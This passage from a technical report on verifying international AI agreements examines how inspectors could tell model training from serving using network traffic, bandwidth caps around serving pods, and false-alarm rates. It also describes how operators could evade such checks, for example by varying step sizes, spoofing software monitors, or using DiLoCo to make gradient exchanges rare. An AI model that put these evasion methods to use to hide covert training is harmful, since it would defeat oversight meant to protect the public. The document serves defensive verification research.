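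The closest work to the network problem is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which looks for the repeating pattern of training steps in the power use of a whole facility. It tracks the length of a step, which may drift over time, with the Viterbi algorithm, a method for finding the most likely sequence of values of a hidden quantity from noisy data. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the alternative was a declared inference workload, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs a power meter that takes at least two readings per second.

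Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. At its strongest, this variation hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the variation also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

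The same tracking method could in principle follow bursts in network traffic, where an observer would also know which machines were sending. But facility power and network flows respond differently to serving, so the detection rates may not apply to flows. A test on flow records would need traces from both training and serving jobs. It should include decode groups with expert parallelism, since their fixed membership and heavy traffic between nodes make them especially easy to mistake for training.

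## Testing timing, volume and topology

A fixed set of chips that exchanges heavy traffic at a steady rhythm may be training a model or serving one. Knowing which collectives the chips run helps little in telling the two apart. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), a simulation study of the links inside large pods, lists all-reduce, reduce-scatter, all-gather and all-to-all among the operations used in ordinary serving. An observer can still check how much data the chips move, what changes that amount, and how long the chips can work without exchanging data.

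### Tensor-parallel traffic per token

Suppose eight chips share a dense model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per token. Each token adds 16,384 bytes to every all-reduce. In a ring of eight, each chip sends 1.75 times that, or 28,672 bytes. With two all-reduces per layer, each chip sends

2 × 80 × 28,672 bytes ≈ 4.6 MB per token

in a forward pass, which is all that serving needs. Shyam, Golubeva and Anthony (2026), in *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference*, give formulas for training as well. The backward pass doubles the volume to 9.2 MB. If the chips also recompute all their activations, it rises to 13.8 MB.

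However, an outsider can see only bytes, not tokens, and a chip that serves 2,000 tokens sends as much tensor traffic as one that trains on 1,000. Comparing traffic rates doesn't reveal the twofold difference in traffic per token either, because training also takes longer per token. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training takes three times as much computation per token as serving, or four times with full recomputation.

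| Work | Sent per token by each chip | Computation per token | Sent per unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 4.6 MB | 1 | 4.6 MB |
| Training | 9.2 MB | 3 | 3.1 MB |
| Training with full recomputation | 13.8 MB | 4 | 3.4 MB |

For the same amount of computation, training therefore produces less tensor traffic than prefill. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, each chip sends about 60 GB per second to the others in its node during training. If the same chips did prefill at the same computing speed, they would process about 19,700 tokens per second and each send about 90 GB per second. The decode server with 64 requests sent 12 GB per second. The training rate falls between the rates for prefill and decode, so a service that mixes the two could produce the same rate as training.

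Software choices make training and serving even harder to tell apart by traffic volume. SGLang's substitute for the two all-reduces halves the traffic around some layers, and sending activations at one byte per value would halve it again. An inspector who divided the traffic between chips by the number of users' tokens counted at the edge of the building could still be misled, because cached prompts need little new computation and reasoning models generate many tokens that users never receive.

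### What makes the volume change

The size of the gradient exchange depends on different factors. The table compares one chip's traffic for different amounts of text, using the same model throughout and 64 copies of it for training.

| Tokens processed by each copy | Serving, within a copy | Training, within a copy | Training, between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 150 GB | 301 GB | 34.5 GB |
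| 65,536 | 301 GB | 601 GB | 34.5 GB |
| 131,072 | 601 GB | 1,203 GB | 34.5 GB |

A reading of 301 GB or 601 GB within a copy of the model could come from either training or serving. Between copies, only training sends a fixed 34.5 GB at every step.

An observer can test this without knowing the number of tokens, because delays lengthen some training steps without changing the size of the gradient. A service that sends at a constant rate would send about 16% more data in 9.45 seconds, the length of the Tencent job's longest step, than in 8.18 seconds, the length of its shortest.

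KV transfers do pass between machines that hold complete copies of the model, but their size grows with the amount of text. With eight KV heads of 128 values per layer, the cache for this model takes 328 KB per token, or 41 KB for each of the eight chips. To send 34.5 GB, a chip would have to send the cache for about 842,000 tokens. At 19,700 tokens per second, that takes 43 seconds. A training chip with 10-second steps would send its gradient four times in that period.

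This ceiling applies only if the chips compute every cache they send. *CALVO* (2026) describes services that pool the idle memory of many servers to store KV caches and load them over the network when a request arrives. If the pool already holds the cache for most of a long prompt, loading it can take longer than computing the rest. The paper predicts that such network-intensive serving will become a mainstream workload. A serving machine could then keep its link full for long periods, although the volume would still vary with the requests.

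Serving can also produce traffic that doesn't grow with the amount of text. Shyam and colleagues propose a layout for long prompts in which each chip stores part of the weights and works on part of the prompt, and the weights travel from chip to chip. In their reference model, with 32 layers and 4,096 values per token, each of eight chips transfers about 15.6 GB of weights per forward pass, whether the pass covers a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. By their formulas, the layout needs less communication than tensor parallelism only above roughly 33,000 tokens per pass, which limits it to a narrow range of work. They designed it to stay inside a node, so only an observer with access to the links there would see this traffic and could mistake it for training.

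### The features side by side

The table applies the same comparison to the features that an observer can measure once the groups are known.

| Feature | Cause in training | Serving traffic that imitates it | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle length | A large batch takes seconds to process | Offline jobs in fixed batches | Moderate: rules out the fast rhythm of decoding |
| Regularity | Every step repeats the same work | Full decode batches, padded messages | Low |
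| Message size | Gradients are as large as the model | Long prompts, KV caches, weight loading | Low for single messages |
| Bytes per cycle | Model size fixes the volume | Decoding with a constant batch | High if cycle length varies and volume doesn't |
| Dependence on request load | Users' requests have no effect | Services with a permanent queue | High if the load changes |
| Direction | Each chip sends as much as it receives | Tensor and expert exchanges | Moderate: rules out KV transfers |
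| Group size | It equals the number of copies | Tensor and expert groups | Low alone, but needed to work out model size |
| Persistence of partners | The layout stays fixed | Tensor, pipeline and expert groups | Moderate: rules out most KV transfers |
| Links between corresponding chips in different copies | They hold the same part of the model | KV transfers between equal layouts | High only together with volume and direction |

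The counts and sizes of individual messages are the easiest features to misread. In *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025) logged more than 600,000 all-reduces and about 3,000 all-gathers while DeepSeek-V3 answered eight queries on 16 GPUs. All-reduces also dominated their training and fine-tuning jobs, though the transfers in those jobs were much larger.

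Even the difference in size can reverse when single messages are compared, with serving sending a larger one than training. Si and colleagues describe training gradients that cross Meta's network in 8 MB pieces. When the 80-layer model serves a prompt of 16,384 tokens, one all-reduce carries 268 MB. It therefore makes more sense to measure the total data in a burst than the size of its largest message.

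Besides watching request load, an inspector can have the operator change it. If the operator sends half of a service's users elsewhere for ten minutes, traffic between its chips should fall. The inspector should measure this traffic in bytes, because a partly idle expert-parallel service may keep its collectives running with dummy passes. The test doesn't apply to offline work, such as generating synthetic text around the clock, which has no users to redirect.

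In the table, cycle length, regularity and equal bytes per cycle all follow from synchronised steps, so finding all three is weaker evidence than finding three independent signs. For example, a decode server with a constant batch passes the tests for regularity and equal volume, because the constant batch produces both.

### Silence between busy machines

The clearest sign of data-parallel training combines timing with topology. Machines work for seconds without exchanging anything, then all exchange an amount of data about the size of the model at once.

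Chips that share one copy of a model cannot compute for long without exchanging data. In DeepSeek-V3's decode groups, they do so several times every millisecond or so, because every expert layer requires it. Exchanges are less frequent during prefill, but the gaps are still short. The eight chips in the 80-layer example would need nearly seven seconds to process a prompt of 131,072 tokens, running an all-reduce about every 40 milliseconds. If a node computes for eight seconds without any traffic to other nodes, it probably holds a complete copy of the model.

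Pipelines are an exception. If two nodes each hold half the layers, each can spend more than three seconds on that long prompt, and the first sends its activations to the second only when it finishes. In serving, these transfers run only forward along the pipeline, so their direction identifies them as serving traffic.

A long gap in communication followed by a large exchange in both directions is hard to explain as serving, because serving does not require large exchanges between complete copies of the model.

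The observer also needs to know that the chips were working, since an idle server is silent too, and power readings would be enough to show this. Coarse network records can also hide a silence. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of an Ethernet-based AI supercomputer, readings came only every 60 seconds, and the switch counters added up all the traffic in a pod, which would hide a silence in any one job. While the researchers studied one job, a second job on six nodes inflated the readings, which varied between 254.5 and 626.9 GB per second on the side facing the machines.

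Periods of silence are good evidence of training, but their absence is poor evidence of serving, because many training jobs send other traffic throughout the gaps between gradient exchanges. The observer then has to look for a surge that recurs at every step on top of that traffic.

### Direction and partners

In a ring all-reduce, chip A may send gradients to chip B and receive none back from it, so traffic between that pair looks one-way. Over the whole exchange, however, each chip sends as many bytes as it receives. KV transfers and weight loading lack this balance because data runs mainly from prefill to decode, or from storage to a server.

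In expert exchanges, the bytes a chip sends and receives are usually close but not equal. Because DeepSeek's experts return twice as many bytes as they receive, a chip whose experts get 20% more tokens than average would send about 6% more than it receives. An observer with accurate counters might use such differences to tell expert traffic from a ring all-reduce, though other traffic on the same link could hide them.

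Jiang and colleagues rely on static communication partners to find training jobs, but the tensor and expert groups used in serving also have static partners. Gupta and colleagues found that only a handful of the 16 GPUs in their serving test exchanged data with each other, and they saw the same sparse pattern in training and fine-tuning. Chips therefore generally have few, stable partners when a model is split across them.

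Over time, KV transfers reach more partners than ring traffic does. Ojewale simulated a 64-GPU cluster with four prefill instances and 12 decode instances of four GPUs each, using 23,000 real requests. If a scheduler in such a cluster chose decode instances at random, one prefill instance would on average have sent caches to about 11 of the 12 after 30 requests. Real schedulers don't choose at random, but the list of partners would still grow. A chip in a ring keeps one partner to send to and one to receive from, unless a machine fails and the ring has to change.

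Links between corresponding chips are not enough to identify data-parallel training, because model serving may produce them too. In Ojewale's simulation, each cache moves as four parallel flows between GPUs. If the sending and receiving instances split the model in the same way, each chip would send to its counterpart, much as corresponding chips exchange gradients in data-parallel training. An observer therefore also has to check the volume and direction of the flows.

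### Three invented groups

Suppose an inspector has a day of flow records and power readings for three groups of chips. The operator says all three serve users.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 in 32 nodes | 144 in 18 nodes | 64 in 8 nodes |
| Rhythm | A burst every 5.9 to 6.8 s | An exchange about every 0.4 ms | Irregular bursts |
| Sent by each active chip | 15.5 GB per burst | 12 GB/s by day, 5 GB/s at night | 0.08 to 10.7 GB per request |
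| Longest silence at high power | 5 s | 1 ms | Several seconds |
| Sent and received | Equal | Within 6% | Almost entirely one way |
| Partners over the day | One to send to, one to receive from | Chips in all the other nodes | A growing list |

With only the day's average rate, the inspector might pick the wrong group, because group A sends about 2.6 GB per second per chip, far less than group B.

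**Group A** is almost certainly training, if it is doing AI work at all. Its nodes work alone for five seconds at a time, so each seems to hold a complete copy of a model. The volume stays at 15.5 GB when a step takes longer and when users go to sleep. Corresponding chips form eight rings of 32, and the ring formula gives

15.5 GB ÷ (2 × 31/32) = 8 GB

of gradient per chip, or 64 GB per node. At two bytes per weight, the model has 32 billion weights, which would fit in an ordinary eight-chip server.

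The operator might say that the nodes were passing new weights along a chain, which would also involve fixed partners and transfers as large as the model. But a service has no obvious reason to reload its weights every six seconds all day. A scientific simulation could produce similar traffic, so the inspector would need some other sign that the chips run AI models.

**Group B**, the wide expert-parallel service, is harder to classify because its constant exchanges could also come from training a mixture-of-experts model. But its traffic falls by more than half at night, as a service's should.

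The inspector can also look for the gradient exchange that training would need. Suppose every chip holds its own copy of the attention layers and other shared parts, and each copy has 10 billion weights. In training, all 144 chips would have to combine their gradients for these weights at every step, and each chip would send nearly 40 GB. If the exchanges between experts use 12 GB per second of a 50 GB/s link, the gradients would fill the rest of the link for at least a second.

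The records contain no such surge. Every ten minutes some chips receive up to 5 GB, but the amounts differ from chip to chip, which fits a service moving its experts between chips. Group B is therefore probably serving. If its traffic had stayed level all day, this conclusion would be much weaker, because an operator could spread 40 GB over a 10-second training step and add only 4 GB per second.

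**Group C** has the layout of Ojewale's simulated cluster, with separate prefill and decode. Some bursts are as large as a gradient, and they connect corresponding chips in complete copies of a model. Its machines can also work for seconds without communicating. But 16 chips send nearly all the data and 48 receive nearly all of it, partners change from request to request, and the sizes vary with the prompts. Each of these last three facts is hard to reconcile with a gradient all-reduce, so the inspector can be fairly confident that group C is serving.

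### False alarms

These examples have clear answers because their features have known causes. Real detectors misclassify some workloads, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare training is.

Rahman and Tajdari provide the nearest labelled test. They divided the counter readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU into 30-second windows and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It recognised 98.9% of the windows from training workloads (its recall) and mistook 3.06% of the other windows for training (its false-positive rate).

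In the test, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training really were training. That figure would not carry over to a cloud provider, because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. Suppose instead that a provider has five training jobs and 1,000 serving jobs, and that the same rates apply to whole jobs:

- Correct alarms: 0.989 × 5 ≈ 5
- False alarms: 0.0306 × 1,000 ≈ 31

The provider would find all the training jobs, but only about one alarm in seven would be right. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.05% for nine in ten.

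These rates are per window, however, and nobody knows how they translate to jobs. A serving job that runs for a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If errors occurred at random, each such job would have about 88 windows falsely flagged as training. Raising an alarm after a single window would then implicate every customer, while requiring most windows in an hour to look like training would implicate almost none. But errors probably cluster, since a service that resembles training at one moment is likely to resemble it an hour later. The figure of 31 false alarms corresponds to complete clustering, in which about 3% of serving jobs look like training all the time.

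A second test on the 36 flagged jobs would help most if it failed for different reasons than the first. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations had the same ratio of computation to memory traffic as training, and that some prefill workloads were a near match. Prefill also resembles training in its tensor traffic, so a network test that relied on that traffic could repeat the first test's mistakes. A test that looks for gradient exchange between copies of the model should do better.

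The study is also limited evidence for the network problem, because it used at most eight GPUs in one node and, as it acknowledges, did not test serving many users at once. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise the all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic of sharded training on NVLink. None of their nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier could have detected only indirect effects of that traffic, for example on power or on how busy the chips were.

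No published labelled test appears to separate training from serving using only the communication between chips. *NVBleed* (2025) comes close in method. It monitored a single NVLink connection and identified which of several programs another user was running, with 50 recordings of each. The programs included eight scientific applications and ten deep-learning models, but *NVBleed* recorded the models only in training. Gupta and colleagues logged both training and serving, but compared the traffic without building a classifier.

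Research on detecting training from power use has progressed faster. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for this kind of detection. Gargiulo and Kulp have since tested such methods, as have Kimpson and colleagues.

Kimpson and colleagues' simulations include small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background even when the main workload is inference, and the small training jobs have rhythms in the same range as a large run's. A detector that flags one of these small jobs has found training, but a regulator concerned with frontier models would call it a false alarm. Network records could help distinguish small jobs from large ones, because they show the number of machines and the approximate size of the model as well as the rhythm.

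Labelled traffic from real services would be the hardest thing for an outside researcher to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could get temporary access to an operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of the work they must classify. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* includes a detector that learns without examples of training, evasion or non-AI work. A network monitor might similarly learn the traffic of a declared service under known loads and report departures from it. Each new model or layout would count as a departure, so the inspector would have to record the service's traffic again after every change.

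## Measuring and limiting traffic between model copies

An inspector can draw a boundary around one serving copy of a model and count the bytes that cross it, without having to interpret bursts of traffic or which chips communicate with each other. Traffic inside the boundary is unrestricted. Serving requires little traffic across the boundary beyond users' prompts and the model's answers, while training requires each copy to send and receive a gradient the size of the model. The inspector can use the count to raise an alarm, and can also require equipment that caps the traffic, making training across the boundary too slow to be worthwhile.

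### From fixed sets to bandwidth caps

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but that an owner cannot easily connect to other chips. Manufacturers would have to build this into new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapted the idea to chips already in use by putting the limit in the networking equipment around them. A physical switch would give each pod of chips either a fast connection, such as 400 Gb/s, or a very slow one, such as 1 Mb/s. Cameras and occasional visits could confirm the switch's position.

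AI companies also have reason to cap uploads from a data centre, because a cap slows down anyone trying to steal a model's weights. Anthropic includes such caps in its security measures. The right limit depends on the purpose. If a gradient takes ten hours to cross the boundary, large-scale training is impractical, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once and can wait that long.

Two groups built prototypes in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, working with MIRI's governance team, monitored the traffic between two nodes. The engineering firm Amodo built a traffic limiter for individual trays (the servers that slide into a rack), using network cards with their own processors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes another of its pilots, which taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and recomputes some of the work to check the operator's claims.

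### The gap between gradients and tokens

The case for a cap rests on how much larger a gradient is than the text a model reads and writes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. They assume two bytes per weight, a training step of 10 seconds and a copy that sends and receives the whole gradient at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second.

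For serving, they assume a 72-GPU node that handles 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

They round these to 10^11 and 10^6, a ratio of 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same comparison for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100 chips. The table shows both estimates, which count traffic in one direction only.

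| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 810 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Time per step | 6.2 s | 10 s |
| Gradient traffic | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Tokens served per second | 40,000 | 720,000 |
| Token traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Ratio | 1.5 million | 93,000 |

The ratio is smaller for DeepSeek-R1 mainly because the estimate assumes 32 times as many tokens per second on each chip.

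Both estimates count only the tokens, not the packaging that real services add. At Cankaya's figure of about 0.4 MB/s per chip for DeepSeek's decode servers, 72 chips would send 27 MB/s, and the gradient traffic is still about 5,000 times larger. An operator could also send bare tokens out of the pod and add the packaging outside it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, just above the 85 KB/s that Llama needs. This would slow ordinary data-parallel training by a factor of about a million. The cap is this low so that training would still be 100 times slower even if developers found ways to cut its traffic by a factor of 10,000.

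Under the same cap, loading Llama's weights would take 75 days, so the switch would have to open the fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse each opening to combine gradients, but the copies would have to train separately for nearly 28,000 steps between openings.

Separate caps on incoming and outgoing traffic would also make it easier to allow for loading weights. Loading only requires data to come in, but a copy must send data out to contribute to a shared gradient. An inspector could therefore allow generous traffic into the pod and strictly limit what leaves it. Llama's answers need only about 17 KB/s of outgoing traffic.

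Pipeline parallelism leaves a smaller margin because pods exchange activations instead of gradients. If an operator spread one enormous model over 128 pods and gave it unusually narrow layers, with 5,000 two-byte values per token, a 125 KB/s cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100 would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

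### A trial on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on two rented nodes with two A100 GPUs each. A small program on each node read the network counters and sent the readings to a database. The researchers then ran two kinds of training and three kinds of serving.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training, dense model | Llama 3.1 8B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training, mixture of experts | Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB/s |
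| Text serving | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Widely spaced bursts below 1 MB/s |

The proposed limit for this cluster is 1 MB/s. All three services stayed below it once their models had loaded, and both training jobs exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. A training run that used DiLoCo to communicate less also set off the alarm.

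The training figures include weights as well as gradients, because both jobs used full sharding across the two nodes and so sent weights over the link in every pass. If each node held a complete copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, it would send only 16 GB per step. Even so, sending 16 GB at 1 MB/s would take nearly four and a half hours, and the 400 steps of the researchers' run would take 74 days.

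The serving figures are less informative about real deployments. The language model ran on a single node, so only requests and answers crossed the boundary. The experiment did not test tensor-parallel or expert-parallel serving across nodes, which produces far more traffic. In DeepSeek's decode groups, an eight-GPU node sends about 136 GB/s to other nodes, roughly 50 times what the researchers measured in training, so a cap would have to apply to traffic leaving the whole 18-node group.

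The services also handled few requests. Image generation came within 30% of the limit at one request every two seconds, and a busier server would probably exceed it. The 72-GPU server in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate would probably exceed it too, at 1.4 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit largely by looking at graphs of their own runs, and expect inspectors and operators to negotiate different limits for unusual services.

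Their monitor raises an alarm if the rate exceeds 1 MB/s at the moment of a reading, or if a node sends more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly limit is needed because readings come only every 15 seconds, and an operator could fit short transfers between them. For sustained traffic, the hourly limit is stricter than the rate limit. A service that sent images at a steady 700 KB/s would send 2.5 GB in an hour and set off the alarm.

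Loading a model also sets off the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of traffic, or sending the weights through a server that the inspector trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

Under the proposed procedure, the operator installs the inspector's software and vouches that it covers every link and that nobody has altered its readings. The prototype covered only each node's main network card and its internal PCIe connection. It also ran on the operator's own machines, and the researchers call it trivial to spoof. A hardware cap is harder to cheat, and it doesn't depend on frequent readings because it slows the traffic directly.

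### Lucid Computing's capped pods

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) describes a design that combines a cap with two other restrictions. The design is meant to stop an operator from secretly training a model much larger than any it already serves.

The operator would divide its chips into pods just big enough to serve the largest permitted model. For example, a pod could be a rack of 72 GPUs serving a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion weights, the design's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. A device at the edge of each pod would limit traffic to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would send every request to one of at least 100 pods, chosen at random, and the pods would have no other way to contact one another.

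The cap is about 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s. Lucid Computing calculates that a rack can read at most 450,000 prompt tokens per second. As text, these take up 1.8 MB/s, or about 6 MB/s when packaged as web traffic, but prompts full of images could need 60 MB/s, about half the cap.

To see how the three restrictions work together, suppose an operator tries to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the permitted size. Training needs at least eight bytes of memory per weight, or 480 TB. A pod has only 30.5 TB, so the operator has to split the model into 16 pipeline stages and put each on a different pod. For every token, about 32 KB of data then crosses each of the 15 boundaries between stages in the forward pass, and again in the backward pass.

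Random routing multiplies this traffic. Only one pod in 16 holds the stage that a token needs next, so the operator has to send the data 16 times on average before it reaches a suitable pod. The design gives the resulting slowdown as at least

T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × C),

where T is the number of tokens per second that each pod contributes without restrictions, S the number of stages, b the bytes per crossing, f the fraction of pods that hold the right stage, and C the cap in bytes per second. In this example,

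12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1,500.

If the operator could compress the activations to a quarter of their size without harming the model, the slowdown would be about 370. Lucid Computing rounds this down to a minimum of 350, so the operator would need at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. At a slowdown of 370, ten thousand racks would need four years to train a model that they could train in about four days without restrictions.

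The result depends heavily on which pods share a router. If the operator could put all the pods with the same stage behind one router, every delivery would reach a suitable pod and the slowdown would fall to about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to move 14 to 30 TB into each pod to restore the arrangement, which would take 30 to 70 hours under the cap.

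The figure of 350 also applies only to a model ten times the permitted size. For a model twice the permitted size with layers of the same width, the same formula gives about 300 without compression and 75 with it.

The design is not meant to cover models that fit inside a pod, although its cap still slows training them across pods. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, a rack holding eight copies has to send 276 GB per step. At 125 MB/s this takes 37 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, so the job runs about 220 times slower. But the cap does not slow training inside a single rack. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, one rack performs 10^24 operations in 40 days. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban all training above that number of operations, so a treaty with such a low threshold would need smaller pods or another form of monitoring.

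Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, generated the appendix with the formula and the estimates. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the assumptions about hardware, compression and the operator's best strategy still need independent checks. Lucid Computing is developing a proof of concept but has not yet built or tested the design.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each, which will include a traffic cap and random routing. A government-funded institute will attack the system according to its own plan, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed. The project can test whether someone can bypass the cap, but it is too small to measure how routing among 100 pods affects training or serving.

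### What serving systems would have to change

A cap set for prompts and answers also slows other traffic that legitimate services send. The table shows how long four transfers would take at each proposed limit.

| Transfer | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a 5,000-token prompt (20 KB) | 0.16 s | 0.02 s | Under 1 ms |
| KV cache for 131,072 tokens, Qwen3-235B (25.2 GB) | 56 hours | 7 hours | 202 s |
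| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model (140 GB) | 13 days | 39 hours | 19 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1's gradient (1.34 TB) | 124 days | 16 days | 3 hours |

Even at the loosest of the three limits, a user would wait more than three minutes for the KV cache to reach a decode machine in another pod, compared with half a second on a 400 Gb/s link. Shorter prompts don't solve the problem, because a busy service handles so many of them. If one of DeepSeek's 32-GPU prefill groups were a pod of its own and had to send every cache it computes to another pod, it would need about 165 times the bandwidth allowed by the 1 Gb/s cap.

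Operators would therefore have to put prefill and decode in the same pod. The rack that Pandey and colleagues model already has this layout. DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode groups would have to shrink to fit a 72-GPU rack, and so would the ones LMSYS tested.

Stored caches are harder to accommodate. DeepSeek's servers read an average of about 11 GB/s from storage for every 72 GPUs, nearly 90 times the cap. A pod could keep caches on its own disks, but random routing would usually send a user's next message to a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Without any cache hits, DeepSeek's prefill servers would process 2.3 times as many tokens. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because every pod could store the instructions that many prompts share.

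Random routing would add even more computation for AI agents. Lucid Computing wants web searches, code execution and other tools to run outside the pods, and each result would come back through the random router as a new request. If an agent has 100,000 tokens of context and makes 50 tool calls, the pods may have to process about 5 million tokens, most of them repeats. The cap allows for the extra text, but the operator still has to pay for the extra computation. Lucid Computing calls the restriction on tools its most burdensome requirement for developers and says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

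Operators who often switch their chips between tasks would also have to adapt. Loading a model with 6 trillion one-byte weights takes more than 13 hours at 125 MB/s, so DeepSeek could not move nodes between serving and research every night unless the inspector allowed faster loading.

### Whether the split is enough

Even a perfect cap would answer only one question about a cluster. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that total training computation or the split between training and inference will be too coarse to expose covert development or deployment. The paper lists rules that the United States and China might agree on:

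- Frontier models must reason in a form that people can monitor.
- Developers must report models during and after training.
- Nobody may deploy a model that isn't on an approved list.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns.

A company could break the last two rules without sending any gradients. A capped pod that runs an unapproved model produces much the same traffic as one that runs an approved model, and a propaganda campaign looks like any other text. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. Taps would hash all traffic into and out of the pods, and a secure facility would later rerun random samples of the work.

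Defenders of caps reply that a facility for checking samples by rerunning them will take longer to build. The facility needs the model's weights, its own GPUs and a way to reproduce the original result exactly. Both sides also have to trust it to protect users' data and the developer's secrets. A cap needs none of this, because enforcing it means counting bytes without reading them, and the operator can encrypt everything. Lucid Computing cites a progress review by Amodo that found good progress on the algorithms for rerunning work, but rated server security, tap installation and physical audits as not on track.

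Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, but the operator could falsify this software. A cap that rival governments could rely on has a smaller speed advantage over a tap, because it needs much of the same physical security. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and radio links, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could carry hundreds of times more data than a 1 Mb/s cap allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals, and Lucid Computing calls for cameras, special enclosures and random inspections.

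Cankaya's objection is convincing for agreements about which models people use and what they use them for. It is weaker for an agreement to stop training larger models, because a cap would directly obstruct that training, while taps would only help to detect it. A cap could also be useful before the rest of a verification system is ready. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification and leave room for less robust methods to supplement them. Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase, followed by taps and recomputation. Once an operator has divided its chips into pods, each with a single slow connection, an inspector has far fewer links to tap and far less traffic to record.

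## Training methods that weaken the evidence

Several established training methods shrink the gradient burst, make it rarer or keep it away from the measurement point. Developers use them to link distant data centres, teach models to reason, customise models cheaply or keep a job on the fastest available links. An operator might also choose or modify a method to hide training, so quiet traffic doesn't prove that a cluster is only serving, even when there is a good engineering reason for it.

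### Synchronising every 500 steps

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for training over slow connections. It divides the chips into groups called workers, each with fast internal links and its own copy of the weights. Each worker trains on its own text for many ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its current weights from the ones it started with, which gives an "outer gradient" with one number per weight. The workers average their outer gradients, use the average to update the starting weights in a single outer step, and begin the next round from the updated weights.

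For example, a weight might start at 10 and, after 500 inner steps, be at 9.2 in one worker and 9.6 in another. The outer gradients are then 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. With simple averaging, the next round would start at 9.4. DiLoCo's outer step uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over some movement from earlier rounds, so the new value may be further from 10.

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one, so DiLoCo changes how often the workers exchange data but not how much they send each time:

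average rate = bytes exchanged ÷ time between synchronisations.

If workers exchange DeepSeek-R1's 1,342 GB gradient after every 10-second step, their traffic averages 134 GB/s in each direction. Exchanging it only once every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, lowers the average to about 270 MB/s.

DiLoCo doesn't change the size of each burst. If the 64 nodes in the 70-billion-parameter example used it, with each node as a worker, each chip would still send 34.5 GB in about 0.7 seconds, then send nothing to other nodes for 83 minutes. An inspector who checks a link at 60 random moments has a 99% chance of catching an exchange in ordinary training. With DiLoCo, the chance is below 1%. An hour of flow records could also miss the exchange, but a day of records would contain 17 exchanges, all of the same size, in both directions and among the same machines.

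Gaps this long have occurred in practice. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four workers on different continents trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and ran for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges.

A DiLoCo worker can contain many nodes, which still exchange gradients with one another at every step. If each building is one worker, DiLoCo removes evidence from traffic between buildings but not from traffic between the nodes inside. The usual bursts between nodes disappear only if each worker fits within a single node.

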